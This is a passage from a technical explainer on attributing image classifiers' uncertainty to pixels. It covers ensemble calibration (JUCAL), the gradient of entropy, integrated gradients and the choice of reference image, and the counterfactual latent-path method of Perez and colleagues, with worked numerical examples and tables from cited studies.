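where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the class probabilities at temperature T. A variance is never negative, so raising the temperature never lowers the entropy. As T grows, the entropy approaches log K, and as T approaches zero, the entropy does too, provided one class has the highest logit.

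A single temperature can't fix the behaviour far from the training data. With T = 2, a ReLU network still becomes certain, but at about twice the distance. A single temperature also can't correct the two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty separately. Heiss and colleagues describe an ensemble that slightly overstates the ambiguity of familiar inputs but whose members disagree too little on unfamiliar ones. Raising the temperature would worsen the first error, and lowering it would worsen the second.

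Their method, JUCAL, uses two constants. Write zₘ for the logits of member m and z̄ for the average logits of all the members. JUCAL replaces each member's logits with

zₘ′ = [z̄ + c₂(zₘ − z̄)] / c₁

JUCAL then applies the softmax to each ensemble member and averages the resulting probabilities. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, which mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. The constant c₂ moves the members' logits further apart or closer together without changing their average. JUCAL tries many pairs of values for c₁ and c₂ and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out data.

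In a two-class example, two ensemble members have gaps of 3 and 1 between their logits. Their average prediction gives the top class a probability of 0.84, with an entropy of 0.44 nats. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the gaps become 5 and −1, the probability falls to 0.63 and the entropy rises to 0.66 nats. On another image, where both members have a gap of 2, c₂ has no effect and the entropy remains 0.37 nats. The method can therefore raise the uncertainty on images where the members disagree without changing it on images where they agree.

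Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks. It reduced the logarithmic penalty by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods, and a JUCAL-calibrated ensemble of five models could outperform temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50. These results are preliminary and don't cover images. JUCAL also needs some disagreement between ensemble members. If they all make the same confident mistake, zₘ − z̄ is zero and no value of c₂ will reveal it.

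### What an entropy map can explain

An entropy map explains the uncertainty in the model's output, which may differ from the uncertainty the model ought to have. Suppose a two-class network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999. If the reference has zero entropy, the contributions in a complete map add up to only 0.008 nats, so the map gives almost no sign of a problem. If the classifier is evenly split on the reference, the contributions add up to −0.685 nats, and the pixels that caused the mistake may appear to have removed the uncertainty.

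Calibration also changes the map. Changing the temperature leaves the predicted class the same but changes the entropy of both the image and the reference, and therefore the total that the method divides among the pixels. Anyone using a map to find what makes a photograph hard to classify should therefore calibrate the model first and check, on labelled images of the same kind, that its wrong predictions tend to have high entropy.

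## The case for attributing uncertainty to input features

### Why one number is not enough

When a classifier's prediction for a photograph has high entropy, the user could retake the photograph, collect more training images or ask an expert. A new photograph helps if a reflection hides part of the object. More training images help if the photograph contains something the network has rarely seen. If the object itself is ambiguous, neither will help much and an expert may have to decide. The entropy could be 0.69 nats in all three cases, so it doesn't help the user choose.

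Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts can help show whether to collect more training data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found that epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant. High epistemic uncertainty is therefore a reason to collect data, although Wimmer and colleagues later saw aleatoric estimates fall with more data too. But even a perfect split wouldn't indicate which data to collect, or what to change when retaking the picture.

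Watson and colleagues argue that finding the source of uncertainty can be an important first step toward reducing it. Koenen and colleagues give the example of a planner with an uncertain forecast. The planner must hedge if the cause is a volatile input, but may be able to fix the problem if the cause is a lack of historical data. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) write in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* that doctors could make better-informed diagnostic decisions if they knew which input patterns led to the uncertainty.

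Perez and colleagues thought it was easy to see why the leash and the human hand, which raised the entropy in their dogs-versus-cats photograph, would cause trouble. A user who saw these regions on a map could respond by cropping the picture or by adding photographs of animals with people to the training set.

However, the example is weak evidence because it shows only that the map looks sensible to a person. Perez and colleagues made the map with a basic method that they report generally performed poorly in their tests. Editing out the leash and checking whether the entropy falls would be a more direct test.

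### How an uncertainty map differs from a class-score map

With only two classes, a map of the entropy is closely related to the usual map of a class's probability. If p is the probability of "dog", the effect of a small change in pixel xᵢ on the entropy is

∂H/∂xᵢ = log((1 − p)/p) · ∂p/∂xᵢ

The logarithm is the same for every pixel, so the entropy's sensitivities are the class score's sensitivities multiplied by a single factor. This factor is −2.2 at p = 0.9 and zero at an even split. Methods that add up sensitivities over a series of images can still produce different maps for the entropy and the class score, because the factor changes from one image to the next.

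With three classes, entropy maps and class-score maps can differ more. Suppose adding a patch to an image changes the probabilities from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The top class's score stays the same, so a map of that score would attribute nothing to the patch, but the entropy rises by 0.28 nats. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adds that class-score maps depend on the predicted class and often fail to explain predictions that are both wrong and highly uncertain.

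In an example from Watson and colleagues, one feature determines the prediction and another determines its uncertainty. The features X and Z are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome Y is normally distributed with mean X and variance Z². The best prediction of Y is X, so a method that divides the prediction among the features attributes none of it to Z.

For a continuous outcome, the entropy is an integral instead of a sum, and here it equals log Z + 1.42 nats for any value of X. Raising Z from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 2.20 nats but doesn't change the prediction. If X is 0.5, about 95% of outcomes fall between 0.30 and 0.70 when Z is 0.1, and between −1.26 and 2.26 when Z is 0.9. X has no effect on the uncertainty only because we know its value. If we didn't, Y would be harder to predict, so a method that measures how much we learn from each feature can also give X a share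 of the attribution.

The same feature can also drive both the prediction and the uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues describe a model that predicts house prices mainly from size. If a house is much larger than any in the training data, its size makes the prediction uncertain but is still the main reason for the predicted price. Suppose one member of an ensemble predicts $2,000 per square metre and another predicts $2,400. Their predictions differ by $40,000 for a house of 100 square metres and by $400,000 for one of 1,000, and size accounts for all of the predicted price and all of the disagreement. Schiller and colleagues use the house-price example to dispute Brown and Talbert's assumption that features causing uncertainty should have negative attributions for the prediction. Reversing the sign of a prediction map therefore isn't a reliable way to find the sources of uncertainty.

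### Dividing uncertainty by class

Another option is to divide the uncertainty among the classes instead of the pixels. *Not Just How Much, But Where* does this with the variance approximation to mutual information, in which class k contributes

Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2p̄ₖ)

with the variance taken over the ensemble's members. If two members give a class probabilities of 0.47 and 0.53, its share is 0.0009 nats. If they give it 0.02 and 0.08, the variance is the same but the share is ten times as large.

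The paper tests this on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, using 39,970 retinal photographs in four grades of severity, the upper two of which require treatment. The most uncertain 20% of cases went to a specialist. For the remaining cases, the table shows the share of patients needing treatment whom the network graded as not needing it.

| Score used to choose referrals | Share missed |
|---|---|
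| Confidence | 0.439 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.401 |
| Largest variance among the two severe grades | 0.379 |
| Epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) | 0.339 |
| Largest Cₖ among the two severe grades | 0.302 |

The gain depends on how the ensemble is made. These figures come from a network with randomly sampled weights. With Monte Carlo dropout, the largest Cₖ was barely better than mutual information when compared over all referral rates. A related score based on confusion between mild and severe grades did much better than both.

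Dividing the uncertainty by class also separated two kinds of mistake on eyes with the most severe grade. When the network graded these eyes as healthy, the epistemic uncertainty was 0.024 nats, concentrated on the second most severe grade. When it gave them the second most severe grade, the uncertainty was almost the same, at 0.027 nats, but the healthy grade had a raised share of it.

Dividing the uncertainty by class shows which diagnoses are in doubt, which helps a specialist judge how urgent a case is. But a technician deciding whether to retake the photograph needs to know where the problem is, since a smudge on the lens and an ambiguous lesion could produce the same division by class. The retinopathy results therefore support the view that a single number discards useful information, but they aren't evidence for pixel maps. Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches by first dividing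 the uncertainty among the classes and then passing each class's share back to the pixels.

### Conflict between regions

One objection to pixel maps is that uncertainty may come from a conflict between two regions rather than from either one alone. Suppose an animal's face shifts the logit gap by 3 towards "cat", while its leash shifts it by 3 towards "dog".

| Visible regions | Probability of "cat" | Entropy (nats) |
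|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Face | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Leash | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Adding either region to an empty picture lowers the entropy by 0.50 nats, but adding it when the other is already there raises the entropy by the same amount. Averaged over both orders, each region's contribution is zero. The map is therefore blank, even though removing either region would make the classifier nearly certain.

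The best reply is to compare the photograph with a reference image that the classifier is fairly certain about. If the reference has the face but no leash, the leash receives 0.50 nats and the face receives nothing, which correctly indicates that removing the leash would lower the uncertainty. If the reference has only the leash, the face receives the 0.50 nats instead. Perez and colleagues choose a reference in the class that the classifier predicts for the photograph, so in this example the map would mark the region that points to the other class. When the prediction is close to an even split, a tiny change in the photograph could switch which region is marked.

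Another reply is to attribute uncertainty to pairs of features. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) do this for the variance of an ensemble's predictions in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*. If each member is a linear model with weights w, features i and j contribute Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ, with the covariance taken over the members. They applied the method to forecasts of German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020. Around midnight, much of the uncertainty came from the combination of high renewable production and low demand, so they identified the difference between demand and renewable production as a main driver.

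Pairs are harder to display than single pixels. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a full table of pairs would have about 2.5 billion entries. Bley and colleagues therefore also reduce the table to one number per feature. In their tests on tabular data, ignoring the pairs worked slightly better than splitting each pair's contribution evenly between its two features. They suggest that interactions may be inherently hard to assign to single features, and so largely concede the objection.

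Pairs of input features are easier to interpret when the input is text. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) calculate the predictive entropy of a language model that checks a claim against two passages. They then identify pairs of phrases that agree or conflict, and the model uses these pairs to write an explanation of its uncertainty. To test the explanations, they inserted random words into the input and recorded whether the words that changed the entropy most appeared in the explanations. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between a word's effect on entropy and its appearance in the explanation was between −0.03 and −0.13. Using phrase pairs raised it to at most 0.10, which is still weak.

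A visible conflict in the input doesn't always raise the entropy. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave language models biomedical questions and a document that supported the wrong answer. Adding a correct document before it made four of the models more certain, although the evidence was now contradictory. We therefore can't find the source of a model's uncertainty just by looking for contradictions in its input, which is a reason to measure attributions even if single-feature maps miss some conflicts.

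### What the image lacks

Uncertainty may also come from something missing from the image. A handwritten 9 can look like a 4 because a few pixels of ink are missing from the top of its loop. A common attribution method multiplies each pixel's sensitivity by its difference from a reference image. If the background and the reference are both black, that difference is zero in the gap, so the gap gets no attribution even though it causes the uncertainty.

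The method of Bley and colleagues has a similar limitation. In a linear model, a feature with a value of zero contributes nothing, however much the ensemble members disagree about its weight. They avoided this problem in the electricity forecasts by replacing each input x with four inputs, 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, at least one of which is always nonzero.

For images, a better reference can solve the problem. If the reference is a clear 9 with a closed loop, the gap is bright in the reference and black in the photograph, so its pixels can receive a positive attribution. The result depends on the reference, though, and a clear 4 would highlight different pixels.

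In tabular data, the missing item can itself be a feature. Watson and colleagues say one use of their method is choosing which missing values to obtain. *Exploring and Exploiting Uncertainty for Incomplete Multi-View Classification* (2023) classifies objects from several sets of measurements, some of them missing, and estimates the uncertainty of the values it fills in.

These replies work only when the missing information corresponds to specific pixels in the input. The gap in the 9 does, but a photograph from another angle doesn't, and neither does a patient's medical history if the classifier uses only a scan. A pixel map can't show that a different kind of information would settle the classification.

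### Gaps in the training data

Sometimes the image is clear and complete, and the uncertainty comes from the training data. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the example of a model trained on patients aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90 and used on a patient aged 40. Nothing is wrong with the patient's record, so correcting or repeating the measurements wouldn't reduce the uncertainty.

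A feature-level explanation can still be useful here, because the gap involves a single feature. If the explanation identified age as the source of the uncertainty, the developers would know which patients to add. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) measures uncertainty by how badly a model reconstructs its input. This measure combines the errors on the individual features, so each feature's error serves as its contribution to the uncertainty.

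Bley and colleagues tested whether the maps can reveal a known gap in the training data. They trained networks to classify faces as male or female after removing every training image with eyeglasses, and repeated the experiment with hats. On test images, the maps showed the missing item as a primary source of uncertainty, and its contribution fell after further training on the removed images. However, for each item, they examined only the 100 images whose uncertainty fell most after this training. The experiment shows that the maps can reveal a gap that clearly affects uncertainty, but it doesn't measure how often they would reveal an unplanned one.

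Other results are less encouraging. Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of small patches in images of handwritten digits, expecting the altered patches to rise in the ranking of sources of uncertainty. The patches fell on average with every method tested.

It can also be unclear where the uncertainty should appear. *ValUES* (2024) describes networks trained to outline spheres and tested on objects with other shapes and colours. The correct uncertainty map depends on whether the network learned to recognise the spheres by shape, brightness or something else, and the training images alone don't show which.

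Some gaps in the training data are missing combinations of features. Suppose all the young patients in the data have low blood pressure and all the old patients have high blood pressure. A young patient with high blood pressure is unlike any of them, though both values are common. A map might mark age, blood pressure or both, but the developers would have to examine the training data to discover that only the combination is missing.

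## Dividing entropy among pixels by a path integral

### The gradient of entropy

The simplest way to divide entropy among pixels is to measure how much it changes when each pixel changes slightly. These rates of change form the gradient of the entropy, which standard software computes in one backward pass through the network. Pixels affect the entropy only through the logits, so we first work out how the entropy changes with a single logit zₖ.

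When zₖ rises, the probability of class k rises and all the others fall. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂pⱼ/∂zₖ = pⱼ([j = k] − pₖ)

where [j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of −pⱼ log pⱼ with respect to pⱼ is −(log pⱼ + 1). By the chain rule,

∂H/∂zₖ = −Σⱼ (log pⱼ + 1) · pⱼ([j = k] − pₖ) = −pₖ(log pₖ + 1) + pₖ Σⱼ pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1)

The last sum equals 1 − H, because the probabilities add up to 1 and Σ p log p is −H. Substituting this gives

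∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ(log pₖ + H)

Since −log pₖ is the surprise of class k and H is the average surprise, the derivative of H with respect to class k's logit is the class's surprise minus the average, multiplied by the class's probability. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes this derivative as a weighted deviation from the mean and uses it to train networks that avoid very low entropy. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83 nats and the derivatives are −0.28, 0.14 and 0.14. Raising the top class's logit slightly lowers the entropy, and raising either of the others slightly increases it. The derivatives sum to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the entropy, unchanged.

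*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula and points out that the gradient involves every class. A pixel can therefore affect the entropy by changing the logit of even an unlikely class.

If all K classes are equally likely, every class has a surprise of log K, which is also the average, so every derivative is zero. The derivative for a pixel is

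∂H/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂H/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

so it is zero for every pixel, whatever the network has learned. A plain gradient map is blank for exactly the images with the greatest entropy. It is also blank, or nearly so, when a classifier with a thousand classes is evenly split between two of them and gives the rest almost no probability.

The gradient is also weak near an even split. *Confidence Falls Short* (2026) shows that its squared length shrinks with the square of the distance from a uniform prediction. With two classes, let g be the gap between the logits and p the probability of one class. The derivative of the entropy with respect to g is −g · p(1 − p). Its size is 0.02 at a gap of 0.1, peaks at 0.22 at a gap of about 1.5, where the top class has a probability of 0.82, and falls to 0.01 at a gap of 6. Moderately confident predictions therefore have the strongest gradients, and the brightness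 of a gradient map is a poor guide to the classifier's uncertainty.

### Integrated gradients

Even if the entropy is flat at the image, it must change somewhere along any path to an image that the classifier is certain about. Adding up the gradients along such a path therefore captures changes in entropy that the gradient at the original image doesn't show.

This is the idea of integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced to explain class scores, which have a similar problem. In the paper's example, a network with one input x outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output isn't 0.

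To apply the method to entropy, choose a path γ(α) that starts at the reference x⁰ when α = 0 and ends at the image x when α = 1. The contribution of pixel i is

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂H/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which the pixel changes along the path. On a straight path, γ(α) = x⁰ + α(x − x⁰), each pixel changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ⁰, and the formula becomes

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂H/∂xᵢ(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα

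The proof of completeness takes two steps. By the chain rule, the entropy changes along the path at the rate

d/dα H(γ(α)) = Σᵢ ∂H/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α)

The right-hand side is the sum over pixels of the quantities inside the integrals. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

Σᵢ aᵢ = H(γ(1)) − H(γ(0)) = H(x) − H(x⁰)

This is the gradient theorem, the fundamental theorem of calculus for paths. ReLU units put kinks in the entropy, but a path normally crosses the kinks at isolated points, so we can apply the theorem to each smooth piece and add the results.

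Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. To test for numerical error, they recommend checking completeness, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference in output, and adding steps if they don't.

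Integrated gradients also assign a contribution of zero to any pixel that never affects the classifier's output. Two networks that compute the same function produce the same map, however they are built. The method is linear, so the map for a weighted sum of two outputs is the weighted sum of their maps. Since total uncertainty is the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts, the maps of the two parts add up to the map of the total when all three use the same path. Class-score maps can't be combined into an entropy map this way, because entropy isn't a weighted sum of the class probabilities.

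### A two-pixel example

Suppose a two-class classifier takes two pixels as input, and its logit gap is g = x₁ − x₂. For the image (2, 2), the gap is zero, so each class has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If p is the probability of either class, the derivative of the entropy is −g · p(1 − p) with respect to x₁ and +g · p(1 − p) with respect to x₂. Both derivatives are zero at this image.

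With a black reference, (0, 0), every image on the straight path has two equal pixels. The gap is zero along the whole path, so the gradient is also zero and both pixels get zero attribution. A white reference would give the same result.

With the reference (4, 0), the gap starts at 4 and the entropy at 0.09 nats. Along the path, pixel 1 falls by 2 and pixel 2 rises by 2. Their derivatives are also equal and opposite, so each pixel gets half of the increase in entropy, (0.69 − 0.09)/2, or about 0.30 nats.

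The reference (2, −2) also has a gap of 4 and an entropy of 0.09 nats, but it differs from the image only in pixel 2, so pixel 2 gets all 0.60 nats and pixel 1 gets none. A value of −2 would be darker than black, but the reference (6, 2) has the same gap and uses only possible pixel values. With that reference, pixel 1 gets the whole amount.

| Reference | Entropy of reference (nats) | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
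|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| (2, −2) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (6, 2) | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

A reference must have low entropy for the map to account for most of the uncertainty, but low entropy doesn't determine how that uncertainty is divided among the pixels. The classifier predicts the same class with equal certainty for the last three references in the table, yet they give three different maps. Each map correctly divides the entropy difference between the image and its own reference, and each reference makes the image unambiguous in a different way.

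Even if we choose the reference closest to the image, which pixel gets the attribution can depend on how we measure distance. The reference (4, 0) is the closest of the three by the sum of squared differences, but if we add up absolute differences instead, all three are at a distance of 4, and so is every mixture of them.

The number of steps also matters in this example. With the reference (4, 0), a one-step sum that evaluates the gradient only at the image gives zero, like the plain gradient map. Four steps give 0.27 nats per pixel and twenty give 0.30.

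### Different paths, different shares

The sum of the contributions depends only on the endpoints, but each pixel's share also depends on the path. In the two-pixel example with the black reference, we could raise pixel 1 from 0 to 2 before changing pixel 2. The gap then grows from 0 to 2, which lowers the entropy by 0.33 nats. Raising pixel 2 then brings the entropy back up by the same amount.

| Path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
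|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel 1 first | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 first | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

The choice of path matters less with the reference (4, 0). If pixel 1 changes first, the contributions are 0.28 and 0.33 nats, and if pixel 2 changes first, they are swapped. Each is within 0.03 nats of the value for the straight path.

One argument for the straight path is symmetry. If swapping two pixels never changes the output, and the pixels have equal values in both the image and the reference, they should get equal contributions. Swapping the pixels in the example reverses the sign of the gap, which doesn't change the entropy, so symmetry requires equal contributions for the black reference. The straight path gives equal contributions, while changing one pixel at a time doesn't. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025),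 symmetry is the only standard property of integrated gradients that a curved path may lose.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the straight path is the only one that always preserves symmetry, and that path methods are the only ones with a certain set of desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to these claims. They give new sets of conditions, each satisfied only by integrated gradients. These results support the method only for someone who accepts the conditions, and none of the conditions determines which reference to use.

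Even along a fixed path, there is more than one way to divide the change in output among pixels. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide the change at each step using weights that sum to one. Integrated gradients roughly corresponds to weights proportional to the gradient, while another method uses the squared gradient. Both rules satisfy completeness, but they can give different attributions. Suppose the output rises by 0.10 over a step in which two pixels change by the same amount and their gradients are in the ratio 1 to 3. The first rule gives them 0.025 and 0.075, and the second gives them 0.010 and 0.090.

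### Choosing a reference

For class scores, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero and no visible signal, such as a black image. A low score for "dog" makes sense because a black image contains no object. But for the same reason, the classifier may be uncertain about the image's class, so the image can have high entropy.

*FRInGe* (2026), which explains class scores, makes this conflict explicit by treating an input as uninformative when the classifier's output has maximum entropy. If we used such a reference to explain entropy, the contributions could never have a positive sum. The map would show how the image made the classifier more certain than it was without any information. That is a reasonable thing to ask, but a user with an uncertain prediction wants to know what made it uncertain.

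For example, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) report in *Path Integrals for the Attribution of Model Uncertainties*, an early version of their paper, that the classifier was fully confident about the photograph of a dog with a leash. The predictive entropy was zero for the photograph and 0.49 nats for the black reference, so the pixel contributions add up to −0.49 nats. The leash and the hand had positive contributions, but the negative contributions of other pixels outweighed them. Although the classifier had no uncertainty about this photograph, Perez and colleagues present the map as showing why the model struggles to choose a class.

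Other simple references have problems too. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) notes that black, white, blurred and random images often lead to inconsistent explanations. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the reference as a setting the user must choose, and each choice as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. A blurred image removes fine detail but keeps the overall colours, so a map based on it can't attribute much to colour.

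A counterfactual image avoids some of these problems because it differs from the original mainly in the features that matter. The best direct comparison uses class scores. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applied integrated gradients to classifiers of three kinds of medical image, with a generated healthy version of each diseased image as the reference. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased, so lower is better. The manometry images show pressure in the oesophagus.

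| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Counterfactual (variational autoencoder) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion model) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The counterfactuals did modestly better than a black image on all three datasets. On the chest X-rays, at least 85% of the attribution still fell outside the region that doctors had marked, and a blurred reference did about as well as the counterfactuals. Some of the attribution outside the region may be correct, since a classifier can rely on features there.

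Geiger and colleagues also prove a bound on the map's error. They assume that there is a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the image only in the pixels that cause the prediction. Using it as the reference gives the ideal map. Under smoothness assumptions, the map for another reference differs from the ideal map by at most a constant times the distance between that reference and the perfect counterfactual. A closer reference therefore has a lower worst-case error, although its actual error could still be larger.

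This argument is harder to apply to entropy because an ambiguous image may not have a single perfect counterfactual. A digit between a 4 and a 9 could become a clear 4 or a clear 9, and there are several ways to draw each. In the two-pixel example, (4, 0) and (6, 2) both resolve the ambiguity in favour of the same class. The bound describes how errors grow once someone has chosen the ideal reference.

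### The method of Perez and colleagues

In 2022, Perez and colleagues published a method that generates a counterfactual for each image and a path of realistic images from that counterfactual to the original. They argue that standard forms of integrated gradients adapt poorly to uncertainty. The black reference is one problem, and the straight path is another, because it blends the two images pixel by pixel. Halfway between an open and a closed loop, for example, the top of a digit is a grey stroke. The classifier may never have seen such a stroke in training, so its gradients there may be unreliable.

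**The autoencoder.** The method needs a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together on images like those to be explained. The encoder compresses an image into a code u of m numbers, and the decoder G turns a code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and codes that follow a standard normal distribution, so codes near zero tend to decode to realistic images. The space of codes is called the latent space. In the 2021 version, Perez and colleagues compressed 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into 16 numbers, and 128 × 128-pixel colour photographs of faces into 256.

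**The reference.** Let ĉ be the class that the classifier predicts for the image x, and p̄ the average prediction of its ensemble. The method searches for the code u⁰ that minimises

d(G(u), x) + (1/2m) Σⱼ uⱼ² − λ log p̄_ĉ(G(u))

The first term keeps the decoded image close to the original, where d is a distance such as the mean absolute difference between pixels. The second keeps the code in the region where the decoder produces realistic images. The third is the surprise of the predicted class, and its large weight λ forces the predicted probability of that class close to 1. Gradient descent starts from the encoder's code for x. The decoded result, x⁰ = G(u⁰), is the reference.

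High confidence guarantees low entropy. If the classifier gives the predicted class a probability of 0.99 in a ten-class task, the entropy of the reference is at most 0.08 nats, even if the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally.

**The decoded path.** A second search, without the third term, finds a code u whose decoded image x̂ = G(u) is a close reconstruction of the original. The path then moves in a straight line from u⁰ to u in latent space and decodes each point along the way:

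δ(α) = G(u⁰ + α(u − u⁰))

This path usually curves in pixel space. If the decoder works well, the gap in an open loop closes through a series of plausible digits instead of fading from black to white.

The decoded path ends at the reconstruction x̂, which rarely equals the original x. Perez and colleagues therefore suggest adding ordinary integrated gradients along a straight line from x̂ to x. In their experiments, the entropy didn't change significantly between the reconstruction and the original, so this segment added little to the total.

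**The attribution.** Applying the path formula to both segments gives the contribution of pixel i:

aᵢ = Σⱼ (uⱼ − uⱼ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂H/∂xᵢ(δ(α)) · ∂Gᵢ/∂uⱼ dα + (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂H/∂xᵢ(x̂ + α(x − x̂)) dα

The derivative ∂Gᵢ/∂uⱼ is the rate at which pixel i of the decoded image changes with the j-th number in the code, at the current point on the path through latent space. Multiplying by uⱼ − uⱼ⁰ and summing over j gives the pixel's rate of change along the path. A simple way to approximate the first integral is to decode images at successive points on the path, multiply each pixel's entropy gradient by that pixel's change from one image to the next, and add up the products to get the pixel's contribution.

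Summed over all pixels, the first part of the formula equals H(x̂) − H(x⁰) and the second equals H(x) − H(x̂), by the gradient theorem. The entropy of the reconstruction, H(x̂), cancels, so the contributions sum to H(x) − H(x⁰). Since the reference has almost no entropy, this is nearly all the entropy of the image. If the image has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the reference 0.08, the map accounts for 0.61 nats, or 88% of the total. Omitting the straight segment would add an error equal to the difference in entropy between the reconstruction and the image.

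In maps of the most uncertain digits, most contributions were positive and fell where ink was missing or excessive. With a black reference, the pixels where ink was missing would have had zero contribution. On photographs of faces, maps for a smile classifier marked areas around the mouth and cheeks. These observations come from inspecting selected examples, though Perez and colleagues also ran masking experiments.

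### Aleatoric and epistemic maps

The same path can divide the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty. With pᵐ again the prediction of member m and p̄ the average, the gradient of the total uncertainty is

∂H(p̄)/∂xᵢ = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ log p̄ₖ · ∂pₖᵐ/∂xᵢ

For the aleatoric part, the method replaces log p̄ₖ with log pₖᵐ, so that each member's gradient is weighted by the logarithm of its own probability. Subtracting the aleatoric gradient from the total gradient leaves the epistemic gradient:

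(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ log(pₖᵐ / p̄ₖ) · ∂pₖᵐ/∂xᵢ

This is zero wherever all members give the same probabilities. Integrating the three gradients along the path produces three maps, and at every pixel the aleatoric and epistemic contributions add up to the total.

The same reference can be used for all three maps because the aleatoric and epistemic parts are never negative and sum to the total, so both must be near zero if the total is. By contrast, the black image in the dog example had 0.49 nats of entropy, 0.39 aleatoric and 0.10 epistemic, so neither map could start from zero.

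A pixel can have a negative epistemic contribution even though epistemic uncertainty can't be negative. A negative contribution means that changing the pixel along the path brought the members closer to agreement. Errors in the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also carry over to the maps. For example, if poorly trained members make an image seem more ambiguous than it is, the aleatoric map will divide the inflated uncertainty among the pixels.

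### Costs and assumptions

The method takes much more computation than a plain gradient map. It first needs an autoencoder trained on similar images, for which Perez and colleagues made 50 passes through the training data for digits and 100 for faces. Each new image then needs two searches by gradient descent. The integration used 50 steps for greyscale images and 25 for larger colour images, and every step needs a gradient from each member of the ensemble. With 20 members, 50 steps take 1,000 gradient evaluations, not counting the searches. Geiger and colleagues also call the extra computation the main limitation of counterfactual references.

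The map depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier. In the two-pixel example, an autoencoder that has learned only images whose pixels add up to 4 could generate the reference (4, 0), and each pixel would get 0.30 nats. With the same classifier, an autoencoder that has learned only images whose second pixel is 2 would generate (6, 2), and pixel 1 would get all 0.60 nats. Two classifiers that compute the same function can therefore get different maps if they use different autoencoders.

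Perez and colleagues tested this dependence by varying the length of the code from 4 to 259 numbers. The average scores in their masking experiments were fairly stable from about 32 numbers upward. This suggests that the exact length matters little once the code is long enough, but the maps for an individual image could still differ between lengths. The test also didn't cover autoencoders trained on different collections of images.

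Perez and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder has much more trouble accurately reconstructing a complex image, such as a face, than a digit. If the reconstruction lacks some feature of the photograph, such as a pair of glasses, only the straight segment of the path can account for that feature's effect on the entropy. That segment again passes through blended images, so the method loses its main advantage for the missing feature. This is likely to happen most with unfamiliar inputs, where epistemic uncertainty matters most, because the autoencoder, like the classifier, has not been trained on them.

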